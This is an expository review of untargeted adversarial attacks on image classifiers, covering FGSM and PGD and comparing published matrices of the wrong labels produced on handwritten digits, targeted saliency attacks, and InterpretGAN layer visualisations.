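# Which wrong labels untargeted adversarial attacks produce, and why

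## Untargeted attacks and how their wrong labels are counted

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier label it wrongly. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label. The errors often concentrate on particular labels. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. Of the altered 3s that the network got wrong, it labeled 77.0% as 5s. If all nine wrong digits had been equally likely, that share would have been about 11%.

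Researchers mostly report how often an attack succeeds, so counts of the wrong labels are scarce for a field this size. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies of new attacks never examine which classes the altered images end up in. The studies that do examine this use different attacks, networks and tables, so comparing their results takes some preparation.

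### From pixels to a label

A grey image enters a classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. (A colour image has three numbers per pixel.) The network passes them through a series of layers and ends with one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z₁ to z_m for m classes. A final function, softmax, converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_m))

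The probabilities sum to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label is also the class with the highest logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) and most later work also use "logits" for the inputs to softmax, but *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for the probabilities themselves.

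Given an image of a 3, a toy classifier with three classes might output logits of 6 for "3", 4 for "5" and 3 for "8", which softmax converts to about 84%, 11% and 4%. The margin against a wrong class is the logit of the true class minus the logit of that wrong class, so the margins here are 2 against "5" and 3 against "8". The runner-up class is the one with the second-highest score on the unaltered image, in this case "5". An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as it pushes any margin below zero.

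The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images on which they tie for the highest score. With ten digit classes, an image of a 3 may have up to nine boundaries around it, one for each wrong digit, and an untargeted attack may cross any of them.

### What an attacker may change

An adversarial attack alters an image x, whose true class is y, to produce a new image x′. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives x′ a wrong label t chosen in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives x′ any label except y. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws the same distinction in its guide to attacks on machine learning. Wei and colleagues explain that targeted attacks are harder because the attacker has to raise the chosen class's score above all the others, while an untargeted attacker only has to lower the true class's score.

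Both definitions are empty without a limit on the change, since anyone can turn a 3 into a 5 by redrawing it. Researchers set the limit with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the difference between x and x′. Three are common:

- The pixel-count norm (L0) is the number of pixels that differ.
- The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The maximum norm (L∞) is the largest difference at any single pixel.

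The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. A budget of 0.3 in the maximum norm lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, so a budget that seems small in one norm can be large in another.

Budgets also differ greatly between kinds of image. Zheng and colleagues allowed 0.3 on digits but only 2/255, about 0.008, on faces. Digits can take so much because their pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people can still read digits through a good deal of grey noise. None of the three norms matches human perception exactly.

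### FGSM and PGD

Most of the counts come from two attacks that raise the network's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one image is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the true class, so the loss grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel would raise the loss, and how steeply.

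The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. To see why such a crude step works, consider a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. Since ε stays fixed while n can be in the hundreds or thousands, many changes too small to matter individually add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. At ε = 0.25, their one-step attack produced an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow digit classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network.

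Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest permitted point if a step leaves the allowed budget. Under the maximum norm, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, so the direction can change as the network's response changes. "PGD-40" means PGD with forty steps. Runs often begin at a random point inside the budget, and the attacker may repeat them from several starting points. To make either attack targeted, the attacker replaces y with the target t and subtracts the gradient term, which lowers the loss for t.

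The random start can change which wrong label an attack produces. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the end points lay far apart. The similar losses are evidence of the attack's strength, but end points with the same loss can still have different wrong labels, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. The stopping rule can also change the recorded label, because an image that has crossed into one wrong class may move into another class if the run continues past the first error.

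### The images

Nearly all the evidence comes from four image datasets. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, CelebFaces for short, has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each picture. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. ImageNet (2012) has 1.2 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes.

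### Reading a misclassification matrix

A misclassification matrix has source classes along one axis and destination classes along the other. The source class is the image's true class, and the destination class is the wrong class that the classifier gives after the attack. Layouts differ in which axis holds the source classes. Zheng and colleagues put source digits in columns and destinations in rows, so the figure for attacked 3s labelled as 5s is in column 3, row 5, while column 5, row 3 gives the separate figure for attacked 5s labelled as 3s.

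The diagonal, where source and destination agree, holds the failed attacks. Leaving them in can make two identical patterns look different. Suppose someone attacks the same thousand 3s twice, with these invented results:

| Label after the attack | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Still 3 | 100 | 600 |
| 5 | 675 | 300 |
| Any other digit | 225 | 100 |
| 5 as a share of all attacked images | 67.5% | 30% |
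| 5 as a share of successful attacks | 75% | 75% |

The first set of percentages mixes up how often the attack works with where its successes go. To separate them, one divides each count by the number of successes from that source class alone:

share of j, given source i = N(i→j) / (sum of N(i→k) over all k other than i)

The matrix of Zheng and colleagues has a zero diagonal, and each column adds up to about 100%, so it already excludes failed attacks. The count should also exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack. Carlini and Wagner note that on a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attacker who can pick the easiest wrong class doesn't need to change 20% of the images. Counting these as attacks would mix the network's ordinary mistakes with the ones the attack causes.

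Dividing by successes means that the two columns of shares describe somewhat different sets of 3s. The 400 images on which the weak attack succeeded were probably near a boundary to begin with, while the strong attack's 900 include some that are harder to attack. A careful table also gives the success rate for each source class, which Wei and colleagues recommend reporting for its own sake.

If the wrong labels for one class in a ten-class dataset were spread evenly, each of the nine other classes would get 1/9 of them, or 11.1%. The share of 3s that became 5s is about seven times that. The baseline changes if a study pools all the source classes and reports only how often each label appears overall. Every class can then be a destination, so with equal numbers from each source the even share is 1/10. *Almost for Free* (2026) pools its ImageNet results this way and compares them with a baseline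 of 0.1%. Pooling is understandable there, because the validation set has on average 50 photographs per category, too few to fill a cell for each of the 999 possible wrong labels. But pooled results don't show which source classes produced which wrong labels, as a matrix would.

A single cell describes only one destination. To measure how concentrated a whole line is, one can use entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

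where pⱼ is the share going to destination j, and empty cells count as zero. If every image goes to the same wrong class, H is 0 bits. If the images spread evenly over nine classes, H reaches its maximum of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. From the published matrix, the 3s come to about 1.30 bits and the 1s to about 2.29. Raising 2 to the power H turns these into something easier to picture: the 3s are as concentrated as if they spread evenly over two or three digits, and the 1s as if over five. Wei and colleagues apply the same formula to the probabilities that a network gives for one image, where it measures the network's uncertainty about that image. The two uses are easy to confuse.

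Entropy doesn't show which wrong labels an attack produces. Two networks could both score 1.30 bits on attacked 3s while one labels them mostly as 5s and the other mostly as 8s. Entropy is also uninformative for a classifier with only two classes, such as the gender classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on CelebFaces, because there is only one possible wrong label and the entropy is always zero.

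### Uneven, stable, explained

One matrix is enough to establish whether the destinations are uneven. With a thousand images of a digit, the sampling error on a share of 77% is a little over one percentage point, far too small to explain the gap between 77% and 11%. How surprising the unevenness is depends on what one expected. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2022) starts from the view that an untargeted perturbation can go in any direction, so its label should in theory be unpredictable. Carlini and Wagner had described the untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest. On their description, an even spread would be the surprising result, because the closest class would have to vary evenly across images. The 1/9 baseline is best used for comparison,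 not as a prediction.

Results from one network under one attack cannot show whether the pattern reflects something about 3s and 5s or an accident of one training run, however many images are counted. Testing whether the pattern is stable requires changing the attack, the budget or the network and comparing the matrices cell by cell. Even a strongly concentrated pattern may be unstable. In *Almost for Free*, the most common wrong label changed when the strength of the perturbation changed.

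The cause is harder still, because a matrix on its own fits several stories. A 3 and a 5 share strokes, they look alike, and their boundary may lie close by. Telling these apart takes measurements inside the network, or experiments that alter one factor and leave the rest alone. The candidates, several of which could hold together, are these:

- The perturbation reuses pixels already in the image, so the likeliest destination is the one that can be built from the existing strokes.
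- Classes that look alike, or that the network represents alike, become each other's destinations.
- The geometry of the decision boundaries decides, and an image crosses whichever boundary is easiest to reach from where it starts.
- A few dominant labels receive images from many source classes, including classes that look nothing like them.
- Networks pick up the same fragile patterns from the same data, or store several features in overlapping directions, so that a push against one class is also a push towards a particular other.

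## Counts of wrong labels on handwritten digits

The 77% figure for 3s read as 5s comes from a ten-by-ten matrix that Zheng and colleagues printed in an appendix. Their network has four convolutional layers, which scan an image for small local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers. They trained it only on unaltered digits, for ten epochs (passes through the training data). Then they ran PGD-40 with a budget of 0.3 in the maximum norm and counted the wrong labels. The table below swaps the original's axes so that each row gives the labels for one true digit and adds up to about 100%.

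| True digit | →0 | →1 | →2 | →3 | →4 | →5 | →6 | →7 | →8 | →9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.4 | 22.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20.7 | **39.3** | 1.4 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | – | 14.7 | 0.9 | 23.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 | **33.0** | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 21.8 | – | 25.0 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | **26.0** | 11.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 | – | 0.0 | **77.0** | 0.2 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 8.1 | – | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 10.5 | **53.5** |
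| 5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 38.6 | 0.3 | – | 11.5 | 0.4 | 7.4 | **39.1** |
| 6 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 8.1 | **65.8** | – | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 15.4 | **39.3** | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | – | 1.4 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 15.0 | **38.0** | 1.3 | 24.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | – | 16.8 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.3 | **47.5** | 4.5 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | – |

Every row is uneven, some much more than others. For the 3s, 6s and 4s, more than half of the errors go to one label, and for the 9s, 47.5% go to 4. Among the 0s, 39.3% became 6s. The same share of 7s became 3s, although the paper's main text gives 39.5%, a difference of about two images. The 5s split almost equally between 9 and 3, so five images would be enough to change their most common wrong label. No label clearly leads for the 2s, where 7, 3 and 1 each account for between 21% and 26%.

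The rows can be compared by their entropy, which measures how widely each digit's errors spread over the wrong labels. The 3s have the lowest entropy, at 1.30 bits, of which the cell for 5 contributes −0.770 × log₂ 0.770 = 0.29 and the cell for 7 contributes 0.30. The 6s follow at 1.69 and the 5s at 1.92. The 2s have the highest, at 2.57, and the remaining digits lie between 2.06 and 2.29. A large top share doesn't guarantee a low entropy. For the 4s, 53.5% of errors go to 9, but the rest are scattered so widely that the entropy is 2.25, about the same as for the 8s, whose top share is only 38.0%. The average over all ten digits is 2.08 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about four of the nine wrong labels.

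Seven of the ninety cells are 0.0%. Each digit has around a thousand test images, so 0.0% means the attack never turned a 1 into a 9, for example, or a 3 into a 4.

Attacks often turn one digit into another much more often than the reverse. Of the attacked 6s, 65.8% became 5s, but only 11.5% of the 5s became 6s. Similarly, 38.0% of the 8s became 3s, but only 4.5% of the 3s became 8s. The 4s and 9s are an exception, as 53.5% of the 4s became 9s and 47.5% of the 9s became 4s. The shares could differ this much even if the distances between the digits were perfectly symmetrical, because a larger share for one wrong label leaves less for the others in the same row. For the 5s, the labels 9 and 3 together account for 77.7% of the errors, which leaves little for 6. The difference between 5s and 6s therefore doesn't establish that a 6 lies closer to the 5s than a 5 does to the 6s.

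### One large step instead of forty small ones

Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues had published a matrix for untargeted FGSM attacks, with a budget of 0.2, on a digit network built with TensorFlow. Their matrix includes the failed attacks, so the version below divides each row by its success rate, shown in the last column.

| True digit | →0 | →1 | →2 | →3 | →4 | →5 | →6 | →7 | →8 | →9 | Success rate |
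|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.9 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | **73.4** | 3.9 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 0.1 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 6.8 | – | 12.4 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.8 | **52.7** | 2.1 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | – | 6.7 | 6.4 | **44.2** | 2.3 | 8.4 | 27.0 | 3.5 | 77.1 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | – | 2.7 | **33.1** | 0.0 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 82.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 11.6 | 6.6 | – | 4.7 | 1.5 | 5.1 | **60.0** | 8.3 | 95.2 |
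| 5 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 11.6 | 8.6 | – | 3.4 | 1.8 | **39.4** | 12.7 | 86.5 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 22.6 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 16.3 | – | 0.4 | **32.0** | 2.1 | 95.9 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 35.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | – | **43.6** | 4.4 | 88.3 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 11.2 | **45.1** | 1.8 | 4.8 | – | 3.3 | 84.2 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 33.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 21.2 | 17.0 | – | 99.1 |

The most common wrong label for the 9s is 2, at 33.9%. The image counts behind this table add up to the whole 10,000-image test set, so they include digits that the network misclassified before the attack. Digit networks usually misclassify only one or two images in a hundred, so including these digits can't have changed the shares much.

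The errors here run to a few labels. The label 8 leads in five rows and 5 leads in four. In the PGD matrix, six different labels lead at least one row and none leads more than two. Averaging each column over the ten true digits, with every digit weighted equally, gives each label's share of all errors:

| Wrong label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
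| PGD-40, ε = 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 9.5 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 24.6 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 29.2 | 5.2 |

If the errors were spread evenly, each label would account for 10% of them. Under FGSM, the labels 8, 5 and 2 together account for 72.5% of the errors. Under PGD, 5 is again a common wrong label, but 71% of the images mislabeled as 5 are 3s or 6s.

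The two matrices agree on the most common wrong label for only one digit, 3, which is most often mislabeled as 5 in both. This is about what chance would produce, since picking each digit's most common wrong label at random from the nine possibilities would give 1.1 matches on average. Even for the 3s, the matrices differ in how often the wrong label is 5, with 77.0% in one and 33.1% in the other, and the entropy of the wrong labels rises from 1.30 bits to 2.54.

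Comparing whole rows uses more of the data than comparing only the top labels. For each true digit, the overlap between two rows is the sum, across the wrong labels, of the smaller of the two shares. It ranges from 0%, when the rows have no wrong labels in common, to 100%, when they are identical. The average overlap between the two matrices is 43%, while a table with 11.1% in every cell would overlap with the PGD matrix by 50%. An even spread therefore predicts the results of Zheng and colleagues better than the earlier matrix does, except for the 3s, where the earlier matrix is much better, and the 8s, where it is slightly better.

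The two studies agree better on which labels are rare. In both, the three least common wrong labels are 0, 1 and 6. Two random sets of three digits would match once in 120 times, so the agreement is suggestive, but a long enough search through two tables can turn up a pattern like this by chance.

It is impossible to tell from these numbers why the matrices differ. The attacks used different numbers of steps and different budgets (0.3 and 0.2), and each study trained its own network. Zheng and colleagues also enlarged their images to 32 by 32 pixels. Any of these differences could have changed which wrong labels appeared, as perturbation strength did for photographs in *Almost for Free*. A cleaner design would run several attacks on several networks with the same images. Jung, Akhtar and Hassan did this with photographs in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning* and found that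 the network influenced the wrong label more than the attack did.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison on digits comes from Wei and colleagues, who took one image of a 1, computed one FGSM perturbation and added it at three strengths. The network classified the image as a 1 at strength 0.05, a 7 at 0.1 and an 8 at 0.2. The network, image and direction stayed the same, so the step size alone changed the label. A different image of a 1 was still classified correctly at 0.2, one of only about six among the 1,135 in the test set.

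### Aiming at a chosen digit

Counts from untargeted attacks don't show whether a rare label is hard to reach or another label is simply nearer. Targeted attacks can show this, because the attacker tries each wrong digit separately. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used a targeted attack that completely changes a small number of pixels. Their network was based on LeNet, an early convolutional design for reading digits.

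The attacker first works out how each class's output would respond if a given pixel became brighter. For a target t, each pixel i then gets a score, its saliency:

S(x, t)ᵢ = (∂F_t/∂xᵢ) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂xᵢ|

F_j is the network's output for class j. The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Few single pixels avoid both problems, so the attacker scores them in pairs, where one pixel can make up for a small problem with the other. The attacker sets the best pair to full brightness, recalculates and repeats. The run ends when the network labels the image t or when the attack has changed 14.5% of the pixels.

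Papernot and colleagues tried to get each of 30,000 images labeled as each of the nine wrong digits, and 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. A successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. For the 90,000 attempts on test images, they reported the success rate for each pair of original and target digits. The labels 0, 8 and 9 were easy to produce, while they described 1 and 7 as "very hard to make". These two were hard only relative to the other digits, because even if every failure had come from attempts to make a 1 or a 7, about 85% of those attempts would still have succeeded.

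Since nearly every attack worked, the success rate alone says little about which pairs are difficult. Papernot and colleagues therefore defined the hardness of turning source s into target t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate, and ε(s, t, τ) is the measured average share of pixels that the attack has to change to reach it, not a budget. In practice they ran the attack with nine different pixel limits, from 0.3% to 38.3%, and added up the area under the resulting points. Suppose, for example, that one limit gives 40% success at an average change of 2% of the pixels, and the next gives 90% success at 4%. The interval between these two points adds (0.9 − 0.4) × 3% = 1.5% to the hardness. A pair that needs more pixels changed for the same success rate has a higher hardness.

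The hardness measure integrates only over the success rates that the attack reaches, so a pair on which the attack never succeeds gets a hardness of zero and ranks as the easiest. This flaw may hardly matter with limits as high as 38.3%, but on a more resistant network it could reverse the ranking.

A second measure, the adversarial distance, can be computed without running an attack. It is the fraction of pixels whose saliency for the target is zero before any pixel is changed, so a value near 1 means that few pixels would help an attack reach the target. Averaged over 1,000 images, it showed a pattern across digit pairs similar to that of hardness.

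Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. The difficult pairs needed more changes to leave the source class, but after that, all pairs needed about the same number to reach the target. This matters for untargeted attacks that stop at the first error. In one run by Wei and colleagues that aimed to turn a 1 into an 8, the network classified the image as a 1 for eight steps, a 4 at the ninth and an 8 at the tenth. An untargeted attack along the same path would have stopped at the ninth step with the label 4.

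### The same attack on another network

That run was part of Wei and colleagues' repeat of the targeted attack, which could change up to 15% of the pixels. This was almost the same limit as before, but the results were very different. The success rate averaged about 26% over the ninety pairs. The hardest target was 0, with a success rate of 0.8%, although Papernot and colleagues had found it easy to produce. The next hardest were 6 (1.7%) and 1 (9.7%). The easiest targets were 2 (66.0%), 8 (47.9%), 3 (44.8%) and 7 (38.6%).

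An attack that only adds brightness can draw new strokes but can't erase old ones, so a thin digit like 1 should be hard to produce and a 0, with its long loop, fairly easy. The first study's results fit that expectation, but the repeat's results for 0s contradict it. The pixel limit can't explain a fall from 97% to 26% either, which leaves the network and the details of the program as possible explanations. Papernot and colleagues calculated their derivatives just before the softmax step, because softmax produces extreme values that make the saliency scores less reliable. Wei and colleagues' description allows for derivatives taken before or after softmax.

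The studies agree more on which digits are easy to attack. Both found 1s and 9s vulnerable and 2s resistant. The FGSM matrix also shows the highest attack success rates for 1s and 9s and the lowest for 2s.

Targeted results also show that some pairs of digits really are easier to confuse in one direction than the other. The attack turned 94.4% of the 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of the 7s into 9s. Each target has its own attack, so competition from other labels can't explain the difference. Part of it arises because 9s are easier to change in general, with an average success rate over all targets of 40.3%, compared with 21.3% for 7s. But the average for 9s is less than twice the average for 7s, while the success rate for turning 9s into 7s is more than four times the rate for the reverse.

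For nine of the ten digits in the work of Wei and colleagues, the most common wrong label under untargeted FGSM differed from the label with the highest success rate in a targeted attack. The exception was 1, for which both were 8. Untargeted FGSM turned 3s into 5s most often, but the targeted attack turned 48.3% of the 3s into 2s and only 13.6% into 5s. A multi-step version of FGSM aimed at 0 failed on all 1,135 of the 1s, even though one large untargeted step turned 6.8% of them (77 images) into 0s.

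### Training length, network size and software

Wei and colleagues next varied the network itself. They trained it for 1, 10 and 30 epochs, and in separate trials halved and doubled its feature maps, the grids of numbers that each convolutional layer passes on. They repeated the targeted attack on every version.

| Version of the network | Most vulnerable true digits | Easiest targets |
|---|---|---|
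| 1 epoch | 1 | 8 |
| 10 epochs (the default) | 1, 9 | 2, 3, 8 |
| 30 epochs | 1, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Half the feature maps | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Twice the feature maps | 1, 9 | 2, 8 |

The 1s remain vulnerable throughout, but the easy targets keep changing. Between 10 and 30 epochs, 3 and 8 drop out of the list and 4 and 5 enter it, although the task and the kind of network are the same. Training length had a larger effect than the number of feature maps. Wei and colleagues suggest that with longer training the network learns different features, which changes the gradients the attack follows.

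To compare software, they returned to untargeted FGSM and attacked networks from four frameworks. Networks from TensorFlow and Theano were the most vulnerable, followed by those from Caffe and Torch. The three most vulnerable digits in Caffe were very different from those in Torch. The wrong labels appear only as coloured segments in a bar chart, without figures, so readers can't compare the four frameworks cell by cell. The researchers attribute the differences to the frameworks' network structures and computing libraries, so "framework" is a loose description of what changed.

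These trials don't show how much would have changed if the same network had been retrained from a new random start. In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) partly answer this question. They used Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that produces a chosen label. It succeeded every time on these digits. A full measurement would have taken too long, so they picked one typical image of each digit and measured its distance to each of the nine other labels.

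On their standard network, also a LeNet, the ninety distances averaged 2.28. The shortest was 1.21 and the longest 3.84, so some wrong labels were more than three times as far away as others. Burkard and Lagesse then trained 100 networks of this kind. The average distance barely moved from one to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Changes to the design had much larger effects:

- Moving the convolutional filters two pixels at a time instead of one cut the average to 1.60.
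- Pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of a feature map, cut it to 1.84 when the patches grew from 2 by 2 to 6 by 6.
- Switching the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training, cut it to as little as 1.98.
- Hiding a random half of the input pixels during training raised it to 2.63.

The optimizer result helps in judging the comparison of frameworks because it shows that two networks with the same layout and the same data can still differ in how far away the wrong labels lie. The stability across 100 networks is harder to interpret because Burkard and Lagesse report how much the average, shortest and longest distances varied, but not whether the same pairs stayed close. The average could stay the same even if the nearest wrong label for a 3 were 5 in half the networks and 8 in the other half.

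### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small convolutional network to 98.63% accuracy and attacked it with FGSM and PGD at six budgets, but reported only accuracy, without a matrix of the wrong labels. At a budget of 0.15, accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD, and at 0.30 to 1.72% and 0.41%. Any matrix for this network would depend heavily on the budget, since FGSM would contribute errors from only about two-fifths of the images at 0.15 and from nearly all of them at 0.30. The only wrong label they describe is a 7 read as a 1. That happened to 12.5% of the 7s in the PGD matrix above and 3.4% in the FGSM matrix.

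A new count exists for computer-generated digits. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) used a generative network that turns a list of 100 random numbers into a picture of a requested digit. An evolutionary search kept the lists whose pictures confused a separate classifier, recombined and mutated them, and repeated the process. The search had no perturbation budget because there was no original image to alter. Nesmachnow and Toutouh say that people could still read the digits correctly.

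They ran the search with two scoring rules. The first favoured pictures for which the classifier's highest probability was low. The second favoured a near-tie between the top two labels together with a low probability for the true digit. Nesmachnow and Toutouh give a full breakdown only for the 3s, the digit with the most errors:

| Wrong label for a generated 3 | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
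| 9 | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 33.8% |
| 8 | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 1.6% | none |
| 0 | 1.2% | none |
| Number of errors | 58,512 | 108,399 |

The entropy under the second rule is 1.33 bits, almost exactly the same as for the 3s under PGD, so the wrong labels are about equally concentrated. However, the most common wrong label here is 9, which PGD produced for only 3.0% of the 3s. Among errors made with more than 90% confidence, about three-quarters were labelled 9 under either rule. The label 5 comes second, so it is a common wrong label for 3s in all three counts.

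The large totals make these percentages look more precise than they are. They come from 30 search runs per rule, and each run breeds new pictures from its earlier successes, so thousands of the errors may be variations on a few unusual 3s. The vulnerable digits also differ between generated and real pictures. Generated 9s were the hardest to make the classifier misread, with 1,698 errors under the second rule, whereas FGSM succeeded on 99.1% of real 9s.

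## Generated images and the shared-pixel explanation

Zheng and colleagues suggested that the pattern in their matrix arises because an attack can make some wrong digits largely out of strokes that are already there. On this view, attacked 0s tend to become 6s because a 0 already contains most of a 6, and 7s tend to become 3s because bending a 7 is enough to make a 3.

The attack changes the brightness of pixels but can't move them, so the strongest version of the proposal is about what happens inside the network. The feature maps of a convolutional layer record where small patterns, such as a vertical edge, occur in the image. Brightness changes in the right places could shift the recorded position of an edge slightly without moving the edge in the image. Shifting existing records should use less of the perturbation budget than creating new ones. If so, each digit's most common wrong labels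 should be the digits that share most of its strokes. Zheng and colleagues' evidence is a set of pictures generated from the network's internal values.

### How InterpretGAN makes a picture from a layer

The method, InterpretGAN, splits the classifier at one layer. The part before the split turns an image x into a list of numbers, l, and the part after it turns l into a label, c. A second network, the generator, learns to turn l into a new picture, x̂. Each layer gets its own generator, so the seven-layer digit network needs seven. Before l reaches the generator, a small network compresses it, because the early layers output too many numbers for the generator to train on efficiently.

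The pictures have to look like real digits. To achieve this, Zheng and colleagues train each generator against a discriminator, D, a network that estimates the probability that an image came from the dataset. This arrangement is a generative adversarial network, or GAN (the word "adversarial" here has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers). The pictures also have to carry the information behind the classifier's label. The full objective, which D tries to maximize and the generator to minimize, is

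E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂))] − λ · I(x̂; c)

The first two terms are high when D tells real digits from generated ones. The last contains the mutual information between the picture and the label, which is the amount by which seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(x̂; c) = H(c) − H(c | x̂)

H is the entropy from the earlier sections, and λ, which sets the weight of this term, was 1 throughout. Calculating H(c | x̂) exactly would require the true probability of each label given the picture, which is intractable during training. Zheng and colleagues replace it with q(c | x̂), the probability that the same classifier gives to label c when it receives the generated picture as input. The error from this replacement is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The result is therefore a lower bound:

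I(x̂; c) ≥ H(c) + E[log q(c | x̂)]

The generator can't affect H(c), so it can increase the objective only by raising the second term. Suppose the classifier labelled the original image "6". If it gives a generated picture a 90% probability of being a 6, that picture contributes log 0.9, or −0.11. If it gives a probability of 10%, the picture contributes −2.30. Training therefore favours pictures that the classifier labels the same way as the original. No term in the objective requires the picture to resemble the original in any other respect.

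### A 0 that turns into a 6

For unaltered digits, the generated pictures match the classifier's label but are not exact copies of the input. For attacked digits, the pictures get closer to the wrong label at deeper layers. In the example Zheng and colleagues discuss, an attacked 0 gradually turns into a 6 that keeps most of the original 0. An attacked 7 turns into a 3 that looks like a curved version of the 7. Zheng and colleagues also applied five existing methods that mark which pixels matter to a classification, and none showed a similar progression.

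To measure the change, the researchers fed the generated images back into the classifier and counted how often it gave the true digit. They define a layer's vulnerability as the drop in this accuracy from the previous layer, or from 100% for the first layer. They did this for the ordinary network and for one that was adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images with their correct labels. They attacked both networks using PGD-40 with a budget of 0.3.

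| Layer | Ordinary network: accuracy | Fall (points) | Adversarially trained: accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Convolutional 2 | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| Convolutional 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolutional 4 | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
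| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

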